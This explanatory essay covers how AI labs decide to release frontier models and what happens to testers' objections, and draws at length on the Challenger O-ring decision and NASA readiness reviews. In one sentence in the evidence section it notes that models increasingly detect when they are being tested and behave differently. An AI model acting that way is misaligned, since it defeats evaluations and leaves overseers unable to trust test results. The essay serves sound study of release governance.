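# How AI labs decide to release frontier models, and what happens to internal objections

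## What a release decision is and how objections enter it

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about whether to make a new model available to its own staff, to selected customers, to the public, or for anyone to download. At AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, staff test the model first, senior people weigh the results, and an executive or a small group gives approval. Sometimes a tester thinks the release is a mistake. What happens to that objection depends on practical details such as who sees the test results, who has to approve the release, and whether an employee can take the objection to someone above their manager without losing their job.

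These details matter partly because outside checks are limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field published that February, found no established pre-release mechanism for validating a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. Much therefore depends on whether people inside the lab who see a problem can raise it with the person deciding.

### Frontier models

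A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and summarise a contract. A model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a fixed threshold instead. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model counts as "frontier" if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer can therefore know before training starts whether the rules will apply. But a model can be at the frontier in the ordinary sense and fall outside the legal definition. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most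 of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this figure includes the later stages of training. Anthropic's largest models may well exceed the threshold. From January 2027, a California state department must review the definition every year.

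### Four kinds of release

Release usually happens in stages, and the earliest stage is the least visible. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. Developers normally keep secret what they have at this stage, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published a chart of the company's models over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心, three of the points on the chart, dated August, September and November 2026, were models the company had not released. The November model scored well above the best one on sale.

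Next comes limited access, in which the lab lets chosen customers, researchers or security partners use the model. In a general release, anyone can use it through an app or an API, the interface through which other software sends it requests. In both cases the model runs on computers that the lab controls or rents. With open weights, the lab publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its answers, and people can run the model wherever they like.

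| Kind of release | Who can use the model | What the lab can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Staff and the lab's own automated systems | All access, at once | Work the model has already done, such as code now in use |
| Limited access | Chosen customers, testers or partners | Access, account by account | Whatever those users have already learned or built |
| General release | Anyone with an account | Access; it can also change safeguards for every user | Outputs in circulation, including any that others use to train their own models |
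| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Very little, beyond asking hosting sites to remove copies | Copies that people already hold |

The important distinction is between releasing a model's weights and every other form of release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but can never take them back. Users can also remove an open model's protections. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. They advise developers to treat the choice of release channel as part of the decision. Their example is GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese lab Z.AI, which was tested first by vetted security partners, then offered more widely and through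 an API, and finally released as open weights. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is the company's own account, but the sequence shows how a lab can learn from reversible steps before taking the irreversible one.

The law does not treat the four kinds alike. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them, "deploy" could be read to cover internal use. SB 53, which came later, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and covers internal use in separate clauses. These require a large developer to explain how it reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house, and to regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from such use.

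### The evidence, and the words for it

Most of the evidence in a release decision comes from evaluations, which are systematic tests of what a model can do, how it fails and what harm it might cause. In one example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testers ask novices to carry out the core steps of a simulated biological attack, with and without the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

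A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to prevent harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or vetting its users. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable.

Labs try to settle part of that judgement in advance. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a lab has committed to stronger safeguards. In December 2025, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry was the point where a model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. A safety framework is the published policy that contains a lab's thresholds, the tests and safeguards that go with them, and the rules on who decides. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier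 AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, and nine contained conditions for halting a deployment. The startup Magic had thresholds but no halting conditions, and the Korean company Naver had the reverse.

At launch, the lab usually publishes a system card, a document describing how it trained and tested the model and what limitations it found. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments no later than launch, and they can include these in a system card. Outsiders may therefore see the evidence only after the lab has decided to release the model.

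Competent people who have seen all the results can still disagree about what follows from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several reasons. Test conditions differ from real use. Models increasingly detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A team that finds no vulnerabilities may have missed some, particularly if it had little time or restricted access. People who object to a release therefore sometimes report a bad result, but more often they question how far to trust a good one.

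### Six steps to a decision

Go/no-go decisions go by different names in different industries, but most of them fit a plain model:

1. Engineers and testers gather evidence about the system.
2. Someone certifies it, by signing a statement that a particular part meets its requirements.
3. An advisory body reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, which it cannot impose.
4. A decision-maker approves the launch, refuses it, or approves it with conditions.
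5. Anyone who still objects may appeal to a higher level.
6. Someone records the outcome, the reasons for it and any objection.

In practice, organisations combine or reorder these steps. One person may both certify and approve, and an appeal may come before or after the approval. A readiness review puts certification, recommendation and approval into one scheduled meeting. The decision-maker may also grant a waiver, which is a recorded permission to proceed even though the system does not meet some requirement. An override is a decision to proceed against a recorded objection or recommendation, and if nobody keeps that record, the override looks the same as a unanimous approval.

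Who has the burden of proof affects every step of a release decision. Some organisations require the launch team to show that the system is safe enough, while others, or the same ones when standards slip, require the objector to show that it is dangerous. The side that has to prove its case tends to lose when there is little evidence.

In a hypothetical case, a lab plans to launch a model on Thursday through its app and API. To launch, the model must refuse at least 95% of a test set of 2,000 harmful requests, 100 in each of 20 languages. It refuses 97%. On Monday a tester breaks the figure down by language and finds that the model refuses 99 of the 100 requests in each of nineteen languages, but only 60 in the twentieth.

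She can raise an objection immediately by filing the result as a launch issue. If she files it as an ordinary bug, it joins a queue that nobody will read before Thursday. The head of safeguards signed the certificate last Friday, and it stands unless some rule reopens a signature when new evidence arrives. The certificate is also true, because the average of 97 is above the threshold of 95, but the average doesn't show the weak result in one language.

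The advisory body meets on Wednesday with a two-page summary. The tester is not in the room, and her manager has described the finding as "some residual multilingual weakness", which is accurate but would not make anyone delay a launch. Any member who asked for the results by language would quickly find the problem, but no one asks. The body recommends going ahead. That evening the executive who decides hears about the gap from a colleague and asks the tester whether she can show that anyone would exploit it. She cannot do that overnight. The executive does not ask the launch team to show that nobody would exploit it, which they could not have done either.

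She can still appeal, but that helps only if she knows how, the appeal doesn't go through the manager who softened her finding, and someone can answer it before Thursday. If she appeals and the executive launches anyway, promising a fix within two weeks, the executive has overridden her objection. That may be defensible, because the lab hosts the model and can add a filter for every user. If the lab were publishing the weights, the promise would offer very little protection. And if the minutes contain only the word "approved", the team preparing the next model won't know about the gap or the argument over it.

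### Advice, veto, dissent channel and whistleblowing

People who discuss such cases often run together four things that give an objector very different amounts of power.

A decision-maker is at most obliged to listen to advice, whether it comes from an advisory body or from a tester who urges her manager to wait. But if someone holds a veto, the launch cannot go ahead until that person agrees.

A dissent channel is a defined route by which an employee can take an objection past their manager. It gives the employee a hearing and, if well designed, a written answer by a fixed date. It does not stop the launch unless the rules provide for a pause during the hearing. Whistleblowing means reporting a danger or violation outside the normal chain of command, typically to a regulator. Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers from punishing people who do this. A regulator may need weeks to investigate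 a report and may have no power over the launch.

Confusing channels for raising objections with the power to stop a launch causes problems. A company that describes its whistleblower policy when asked who can stop a launch has not answered the question. An employee who believes that a safety committee holds a veto may raise a concern there and let the matter rest once the committee takes it seriously, even though the committee can only make recommendations.

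### Why spaceflight and driverless cars are useful comparisons

Outsiders know little about what happens to objections inside AI labs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how developers test and deploy their most advanced models as limited, especially for models in internal use. The record is much fuller for spaceflight and driverless cars, because accident investigators gathered testimony and internal documents and published their findings. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission publicly questioned the engineers who had argued against the launch. Investigators also published detailed reports on a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 and on how the driverless taxi company Cruise handled an accident in 2023. These records often show who objected, in which meeting, and what reply they got.

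Other industries have hazards more like those of AI than spaceflight and driverless cars do. Stix and colleagues looked for such hazards and focused mostly on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, because harm from these can spread fast, widely and irreversibly. Spaceflight and driverless cars are more useful for studying how organisations under schedule pressure treat their own doubters.

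The differences matter even for that purpose. Spacecraft mostly fail in physical ways that engineers can name and measure, such as a seal stiffening in the cold or a piece of foam striking a wing. Driverless car failures are harder to name and measure because much of the trouble lies in software, but a collision is clearly a harm. An AI tester may have only a worrying pattern in test results and no agreed account of how it would lead to injury. NASA's engineers struggled to prove their case even with a known part and a known temperature, so an objector at an AI lab probably has more difficulty proving theirs.

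The number of people at risk also differs. A shuttle carried a crew of about seven who had accepted the danger, while a test car endangers people on the streets where it drives who never agreed to the risk. A general-purpose model may reach users in most countries within hours. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few open models, a single flaw can cause failures across all of them.

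Anthropic also develops models faster than the shuttle programme launched shuttles. Challenger's last launch was the programme's 25th in nearly five years, whereas Anthropic's chart shows three new internal models in four months. A two-week appeal procedure might therefore suit a space agency but be too slow to be useful at a lab. However, a lab can withdraw or restrict a model it hosts, whereas nobody can call back a rocket after lift-off, so a late objection at a lab may still do some good.

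The historical record is also biased in a way that more testimony would not correct, because commissions investigate disasters. The engineers whose warnings they document mostly turned out to be right. Engineers who objected to launches that then went well left far less evidence behind, and there may have been more of them.

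## How a flight readiness review certifies a launch

NASA approved each Space Shuttle launch through a flight readiness review, a chain of meetings at which the people responsible for each part of the vehicle certified that it was fit to fly. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, a presidential commission chaired by William Rogers (the Rogers Commission) examined the briefing papers from these reviews for every flight. The papers cover 24 safe launches as well as Challenger's last, so they show how managers described a dangerous fault before anyone knew it would cause an accident.

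### From the contractor to headquarters

NASA divided responsibility for the shuttle into four levels, from contractors at Level IV to headquarters at Level I, and certification started with the contractors. The Rogers Commission traced the process for Challenger's last flight, 51-L.

At Level IV, each contractor held an internal review and then certified in writing that its hardware was ready. On 9 January 1986, Joseph Kilminster signed for Morton Thiokol, which made the motors for the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters.

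That certificate went to Level III, the NASA project managers who oversaw each major component. Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters, and Lawrence Mulloy was the project manager. Reviewers saw the engineering in most detail at this level. Thiokol briefed a series of boards at Marshall, which reviewed first the motor, then the whole booster, then all of Marshall's shuttle projects. The last briefing went to the centre's director. Kilminster and Mulloy signed the resulting endorsement on 15 January. Kennedy Space Center in Florida held its own Level III review of the launch site's equipment.

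Level II was the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, at Johnson Space Center in Houston. His level managed the Certification of Flight Readiness, in which each project stated that it had finished building, assembling, testing and checking its part of the shuttle. The projects also sent Level II their contractors' certificates that design and performance were up to standard. Aldrich relied on the projects to tell him which problems needed his attention.

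About two weeks before a launch, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight chaired the Level I meeting, which most people at NASA simply called "the" flight readiness review. NASA's chief engineer, the programme manager, the centre directors, the project managers and senior contractor staff also took part. Jesse Moore was Associate Administrator in January 1986. He chaired the review for 51-L on 15 January, and on 23 January he issued a directive declaring the mission ready to fly, provided that staff finished the remaining work and the countdown went well.

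A Mission Management Team was on call to deal with anything new from 48 hours before launch until the crew had left the landed shuttle. It held a formal meeting one day before launch, called the L-1 meeting, to close the last action items, discuss anomalies and hear the weather forecast. NASA and contractor managers again signed to certify that they were ready. No technical issues came up at Challenger's L-1 meeting on 25 January. Two days later, after crosswinds had forced a postponement, the team asked everyone involved whether they could launch the next morning and whether there were any constraints, and nobody raised a concern about the boosters.

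NASA's own review team, whose findings form an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, concluded that staff had followed the established procedures for 51-L but that the reviews had not addressed critical safety problems with the boosters.

### How the O-ring fault dropped out of the paperwork

Thiokol shipped each booster motor in segments, and workers at Kennedy stacked them. Two rubber O-rings sealed each "field joint" between the segments, with the secondary ring backing up the primary. A similar pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. The Rogers Commission recounts that a 1977 test showed that pressure at ignition bent the field joint open, when the designers had expected it to squeeze the joint tighter, and that the backup ring could lose contact with the metal. The designers had also expected that hot gas would never touch the rings.

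NASA first classed the booster joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup seal. On 17 December 1982 Marshall removed the R because tests had shown that the second seal was unreliable once pressure had built up. The shuttle's written requirements did not allow such a joint to depend on a single seal, so the boosters needed a waiver to fly. Michael Weeks, a headquarters official, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other officials said NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

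The new classification changed little in practice. Mulloy and other Marshall managers still believed that the second ring would seal in all but the worst cases. In February 1985, more than two years after Marshall had removed the R, a chart shown at Level I listed "redundancy" as one reason the risk was acceptable. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, later said that if he had known the seal had no reliable backup, he would have insisted on starting a redesign immediately.

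In an appendix on the readiness reviews, the Rogers Commission set out the damage found after each flight and what the reviews then said about it. These are the main cases:

| Flight | Damage to the O-rings | What Level I then heard |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Field-joint ring eroded by 0.053 inches | Nothing |
| 41-B, February 1984 | One field-joint ring and one nozzle ring eroded by about 0.04 inches | A technical issue, with "acceptable" erosion |
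| 41-D, August 1984 | Two rings eroded; first soot found behind a primary ring | "Allowable" erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Hot gas past the primary rings in four joints | An "acceptable risk" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | Primary nozzle ring eroded by 0.171 inches; backup ring also eroded | A "closed" problem |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Nozzle ring eroded; gas past the primary rings in two field joints | Nozzle erosion within accepted experience |
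| 61-B, November 1985 | Rings eroded in both nozzle joints | No flight anomalies |
| 61-C, January 1986 | Rings eroded in a nozzle joint and a field joint | No flight anomalies |

The last of these reports came at the review for 51-L, three days after 61-C lifted off. Mulloy also told the meeting there were no major problems or issues.

Detail was lost between levels of review as well as between flights. Flight 51-C had launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest up to then. On 12 February 1985 a Marshall board received an 18-page briefing on the damage, including the conclusion that low temperature had made gas more likely to get past the rings. The Rogers Commission found that by the Level I review nine days later, the briefing had been replaced by a one-page chart that omitted temperature.

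The fault came closest to stopping launches in the summer of 1985. That June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Mulloy then imposed a launch constraint, a formal flag on a problem serious enough to hold up a flight. Under Marshall's 1980 definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy described a looser test to the commission. As he understood it, managers had to check at each readiness review whether the latest damage was within their experience and whether the earlier analysis still held.

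Mulloy waived the constraint for six consecutive flights. Nozzle rings eroded again on four of them, though never as badly as on 51-B. He had imposed the constraint himself and had the authority to waive it, and he was also responsible for having the boosters ready to launch.

NASA's rules required project managers to report launch constraints to Level II. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about this one, and the commission found no mention of it or of the waivers in any readiness briefing. Even full reporting might not have been enough, because the constraint was attached to the nozzle problem and the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint. Marshall tracked field-joint erosion in a separate report, which listed no constraint.

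In December 1985 Marshall's director of engineering wanted long-standing problems closed. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote a memo giving 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, while a task force he belonged to was still looking for a fix. When Rogers asked him why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request but that the staff who ran the tracking system marked the problem closed by mistake, which he said kept it out of the reviews for 51-L.

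The dates only partly support Mulloy's explanation. The problem was recorded as closed on 23 January, eight days after the Level I review, although a note that Thiokol had asked for closure had been on file since 18 December. His explanation also cannot account for the earlier reviews, which left out the constraint while the problem was still officially open.

### Normalization of deviance

The best-known explanation of this history comes from Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who began by looking for a case of organisational misconduct. On the commission's evidence, she told Columbia Magazine, for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA seemed to have "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". She changed her mind after working through the original documents. Looking back on that research, Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, described a decision sequence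 that NASA and Thiokol repeated launch after launch. She called the result the normalization of deviance, and it works roughly like this:

1. After a flight, engineers find damage that the design did not predict, and they treat it as a sign of danger.
2. They look for the cause and calculate how bad the damage could get.
3. If the answer falls within a limit that tests support, engineers and managers classify the risk as acceptable and recommend flying.
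4. The shuttle flies and comes back.
5. The safe return becomes a precedent. Reviewers now compare new damage with the damage they have already accepted, and no longer with the original design, which allowed none.

The baseline for acceptable O-ring damage shifted over time. In 1984 engineers calculated that hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. This gave a margin of about 5% over the worst predicted erosion, though erosion was never supposed to happen at all. Most later damage was well below the limit, so reviewers accepted it.

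When the ring on 51-B lost 0.171 inches, engineers explained it as a special case. They concluded that the ring had been faulty from the start and that the leak check, which blew air into the joint before flight, had used too little pressure to reveal the fault. They raised the pressure, but the air also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and hot gas could then reach the rubber. The higher pressure made lesser damage routine. According to the Rogers Commission, nozzle rings had shown damage on 12% of flights when the test used 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200.

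Vaughan gives three reasons why nobody broke the cycle. The engineers and managers who worked on the boosters came to share a belief that the joint was safe enough. They also worked in an agency and a profession where trading some safety margin for cost and schedule was normal. Finally, the way an organisation divides and summarises its work can hide how serious a problem is without anyone trying to conceal it, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Engineers at the lowest tier of the readiness review argued all day over thick packages of charts, but Vaughan found that by the top review this had been reduced to two pages and ten minutes.

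An AI lab could drift in the same way if it judged each model's test results against those of the last model it released. Each step might look small, and every uneventful release would seem to confirm that the previous decision was sound. A capability threshold guards against this only if the lab doesn't move it when a model gets close.

### Mistake or misconduct?

The rival explanation is that managers knew the danger, weighed it against the schedule and broke the rules to keep flying. Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" model in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), and argues that it became the accepted account of Challenger. Which explanation is right matters because punishment may deter people who knowingly break rules but will do little to deter those who think they are following them.

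Several pieces of evidence favour Vaughan. Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette and was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other shuttle components, and she found a NASA document from before the first flight that told engineers to use them. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had produced the analyses that justified earlier launches. Managers also did not hide the erosion altogether. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a full history of it, outside the readiness reviews, and advised that it was safe to keep flying while speeding up work on a fix. The commission thought this briefing was detailed enough to have required action before the next flight.

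Vaughan is less convincing on whether anyone broke rules. She concluded that the actions the commission called violations had conformed to NASA's procedures, and that a waiver was a signed record of an extra review. But the commission cited a specific requirement to report launch constraints to Level II that nobody met.

Some of the warnings are also hard to explain as routine. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote in a memo that a failure in a field joint would be a "catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan points out that "catastrophe" was an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which was a personal warning rather than a standard classification. Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, came to believe that the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals.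 When asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

Vaughan writes that the damage seemed random to the people assessing it. But when the commission plotted every flight, it found a pattern with temperature. Heat damage occurred on all four launches with joints at 63°F or below, while there were only three cases in twenty launches at 66°F or above. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made that comparison, so managers could not have knowingly gambled, because nobody had calculated the odds.

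This evidence supports Vaughan's account of motive in the years before 1986 and the commission's finding that a reporting rule failed. The two findings are compatible because a manager who sincerely thinks a problem is under control has little reason to report it. The night before the launch is harder to judge because Thiokol's engineers had by then objected openly in a teleconference.

Vaughan's account also suggests remedies that don't require finding someone to blame. NASA could have given the power to waive a constraint to someone outside the booster project, or required each review to compare new damage with the original design. NASA later fell back into the habit of accepting anomalies, this time with foam falling from the shuttle's fuel tank.

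### What NASA asked before Artemis II

NASA still holds a flight readiness review before it launches a crew. Artemis II was planned as the first crewed flight around the Moon in more than 50 years, and its review finished on 12 March 2026, about three weeks before the planned launch. Burt Dicht, who attended the news conference for the National Space Society, reported in *Artemis II Passes Flight Readiness Review* that NASA formally polled each team at the end and all answered "go". The four astronauts took part by video link.

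NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, also asked the teams whether anyone had concerns or disagreements about the mission's readiness. He then left "a little bit of quiet time" for people to speak, but nobody did, according to John Honeycutt, who chaired the Mission Management Team (KWBU, *Artemis II leaders unanimously vote to move forward with mission in April*, 2026).

A deliberate pause makes it easier to object, because a doubter does not have to interrupt a meeting that is heading towards approval. But Challenger's managers had also polled their staff and asked for constraints the day before launch. Only the people in the meeting hear the question, and they can pass on only what their engineers have told them. Someone in Ebeling's position would still need to attend the meeting, find a manager willing to speak for him, or use NASA's formal dissent procedure, which takes a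 documented disagreement to higher management.

The form of the approval has changed little. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026), the launch was conditional on finishing the remaining open work, much as it had been for 51-L under Moore's directive. The difference was that managers had the main known fault fixed before the review met. In February engineers had found a problem with the flow of helium to the rocket's upper stage, and NASA rolled the rocket back to its assembly building, which delayed the launch. Dicht reports that tests traced the blockage to a seal that could come loose under high pressure. Engineers removed it, redesigned another seal to do its job and certified the new arrangement.

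Honeycutt refused to put a number on the overall risk because only one flight had preceded Artemis II. He said about half of all new rockets succeed, and that he thought this one had a much better chance. NASA (2026) reported that the spacecraft flew around the Moon on 6 April and brought its crew home. That result is weak evidence that the review would have caught a hidden fault, since 24 shuttle flights had also come home before the Challenger accident.

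## How the objection to launching Challenger was reversed

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because the cold might stop the booster seals from working. The company reversed its advice before midnight, although no new measurements had come in. The Rogers Commission reconstructed the evening from testimony given after seven people had died. Several witnesses had reputations to protect, but they agree on most of the sequence and differ mainly over what some remarks meant.

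### The afternoon of 27 January

Lawrence Wear, a NASA manager at Marshall, first raised the subject of the cold. At about 1 p.m. in Florida, after crosswinds had postponed that day's launch, he asked a Thiokol manager whether the forecast worried the company. The question reached Thiokol's plant in Utah, where Robert Ebeling called a meeting at about 2:30 p.m. Florida time. He recalled that the engineers were adamant about their concerns, because the forecast was far below any temperature they had data for.

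Ebeling phoned Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project for Thiokol and was at Kennedy for the launch. McDonald obtained the forecast, a low of 22°F overnight and about 26°F at launch time. He asked Ebeling to involve Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, and to have the engineers recommend a minimum launch temperature. McDonald wanted engineers, not the programme's managers, to make this decision.

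The first call with NASA began at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, thought Thiokol was asking for a delay, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions. Lovingood urged Reinartz to bring Marshall's director, William Lucas, into the next call and to warn Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II. He also told Reinartz that NASA should not launch if Thiokol persisted. Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, described the concern to Lucas in his motel room at about 7 p.m. But Reinartz did not recall passing on Lovingood's advice, and he confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

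### The teleconference and the caucus

The main call started at 8:45 p.m. and connected 34 people at Marshall, at Kennedy and in Utah. Nobody from Aldrich's office or NASA headquarters took part.

Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's specialist on the seals, explained why cold mattered. The joint bends open at ignition, and the O-ring has to move into the gap quickly. If the primary ring failed to seal in the first 170 milliseconds, the backup ring would probably still seal, but after that it became less likely to. Boisjoly compared sealing the gap with cold rubber to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Because cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly, the primary ring might fail too late for the backup to help.

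Boisjoly's main evidence was flight 51-C, the coldest launch until then. Gas had blown past the primary O-rings in two joints, leaving jet-black grease along an 80-degree arc of one and a 110-degree arc of the other. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on flight 61-A, which launched at 75°F. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness".

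Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F, their temperature on flight 51-C. Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching either.

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. He later explained that he was appalled by Thiokol's reading of some of the data. Mulloy argued that nothing in the charts changed the existing reasoning for flying the shuttle. According to a widely quoted version of his remarks, he asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the commission that he may have used some of those words to make a narrower point. He said Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one,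 and the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. Before he left the call, McDonald asked him to consider Hardy's point that the backup ring would be in position to seal. McDonald opposed the launch, but Hardy took his remark as an argument for it.

The private discussion, planned for five minutes, lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in Utah, opened it by saying that they needed a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease. Each stopped when he saw that he was making no progress. Mason, Kilminster, Lund and a fourth executive, Calvin Wiggins, then settled the matter among themselves. According to Boisjoly, Mason asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund agreed to the launch.

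The executives' two main reasons were that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as it had in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the backup ring was in position if the primary failed. But NASA had officially stopped counting on the backup in 1982.

The call resumed at about 11 p.m. Kilminster said that temperature was still a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. At Hardy's request, Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it.

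### Who was not told

At about 11:30 p.m. Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Aldrich. They discussed ice on the launch pad and the rough seas that had driven back the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Lucas that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that the two sides had resolved the issue. Lucas was outside the chain that approved launches, and he told nobody in it. Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas, Kennedy's director Richard Smith and Jesse Moore, who had the final say at Level I, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

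Mulloy said he kept silent because he regarded the seals as a Level III issue, one for the project managers, since the launch broke no launch criterion and needed no waiver. Project managers settled many such problems without telling Aldrich. Aldrich replied that the programme's rules required critical problems to be reported to Level II and then to Level I. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that Reinartz might have violated NASA's policy on readiness reviews by not reporting the teleconference to Moore.

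Mulloy's test could not have caught this problem because NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the joints, and Thiokol's engineers were objecting to exactly that omission. On the morning of the launch, an ice team measured a surface temperature of about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster, compared with 25°F on the left. The joint that failed was low on the right-hand booster. The team did not report the readings to the people in charge because no criterion covered surface temperature.

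### How the burden of proof changed sides

Lund told the commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its readiness to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He admitted he should have noticed the change at the time.

No engineer could have met that standard of proof. The commissioner Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's six joints did not fail, so a proof that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong about those five.

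The burden of proof shifted without anyone announcing it, and who bore it depended on which rule each side started from. Mulloy started from the existing launch criteria, so to him Thiokol was asking for a change and had to justify it. McDonald understood that NASA had qualified the motor for temperatures from 40 to 90°F, so in his view the launch team was asking for an exception. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because a huge mass of propellant can sit in extreme cold for hours and hardly cool.

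An AI tester whose late result breaks no release criterion is in the same position as Thiokol's engineers.

Some participants deny that the burden of proof shifted. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young, 2002) quotes Thiokol's Brian Russell as saying that the call felt very much like a flight readiness review, and Hardy as saying that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. But Lund's account of his own reasoning is hard to dismiss, because he was the engineer who changed his position.

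Something similar happened at 9 a.m. the next day, when Rockwell International, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich that it could not assure NASA that launching was safe with so much ice on the pad. Rockwell's vice president of engineering, John Peller, considered critical damage unlikely but said he could not prove it wouldn't happen. He added that NASA normally asked contractors to prove that a launch was safe. A senior NASA engineer at the meeting did not take Rockwell's words as a "no-go", and the countdown continued. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but it also said that NASA appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. Ice played no part in the accident, so this finding can't be attributed to hindsight about the cause.

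Most of the evidence that Thiokol and NASA had about the seals could support either decision, depending on who had to prove their case:

| Evidence | If the launch team must show safety | If the objector must show danger |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 51-C, rings at 53°F: heavy leakage past primary rings | The coldest flight came closest to disaster, so do not go colder | The backup rings held and the crew came home |
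| Flight 61-A, rings at 75°F: lighter leakage | The joint is unreliable even in warm weather | Temperature is not the cause |
| Thompson's test with metal plates: the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and over ten minutes at 50°F | Cold rubber cannot follow the joint as it opens | Flights survived at 75°F, so gas pressure may help the ring to seal |
| Four ground firings, rings at 47 to 50°F: no leak | Nobody has fired a motor with rings near 30°F | The seals work below 53°F |
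| Two gas-pressure tests at 30°F: the ring sealed | The tests used a laboratory fixture, not a real joint | The seals work at 30°F |

The rule in the middle column leads to a no-go decision, because the lack of flights below 53°F counts as a reason to wait. The rule in the right-hand column leads to a go decision, because the same lack of flights means only that the objector has no evidence.

### Why nobody spoke up

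Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room in Utah spoke in favour of launching before or during the caucus. Nobody polled the engineers afterwards or asked Boisjoly to help write the final chart. He accepted that managers had the right to decide after hearing from an engineer, and felt he had done all he could.

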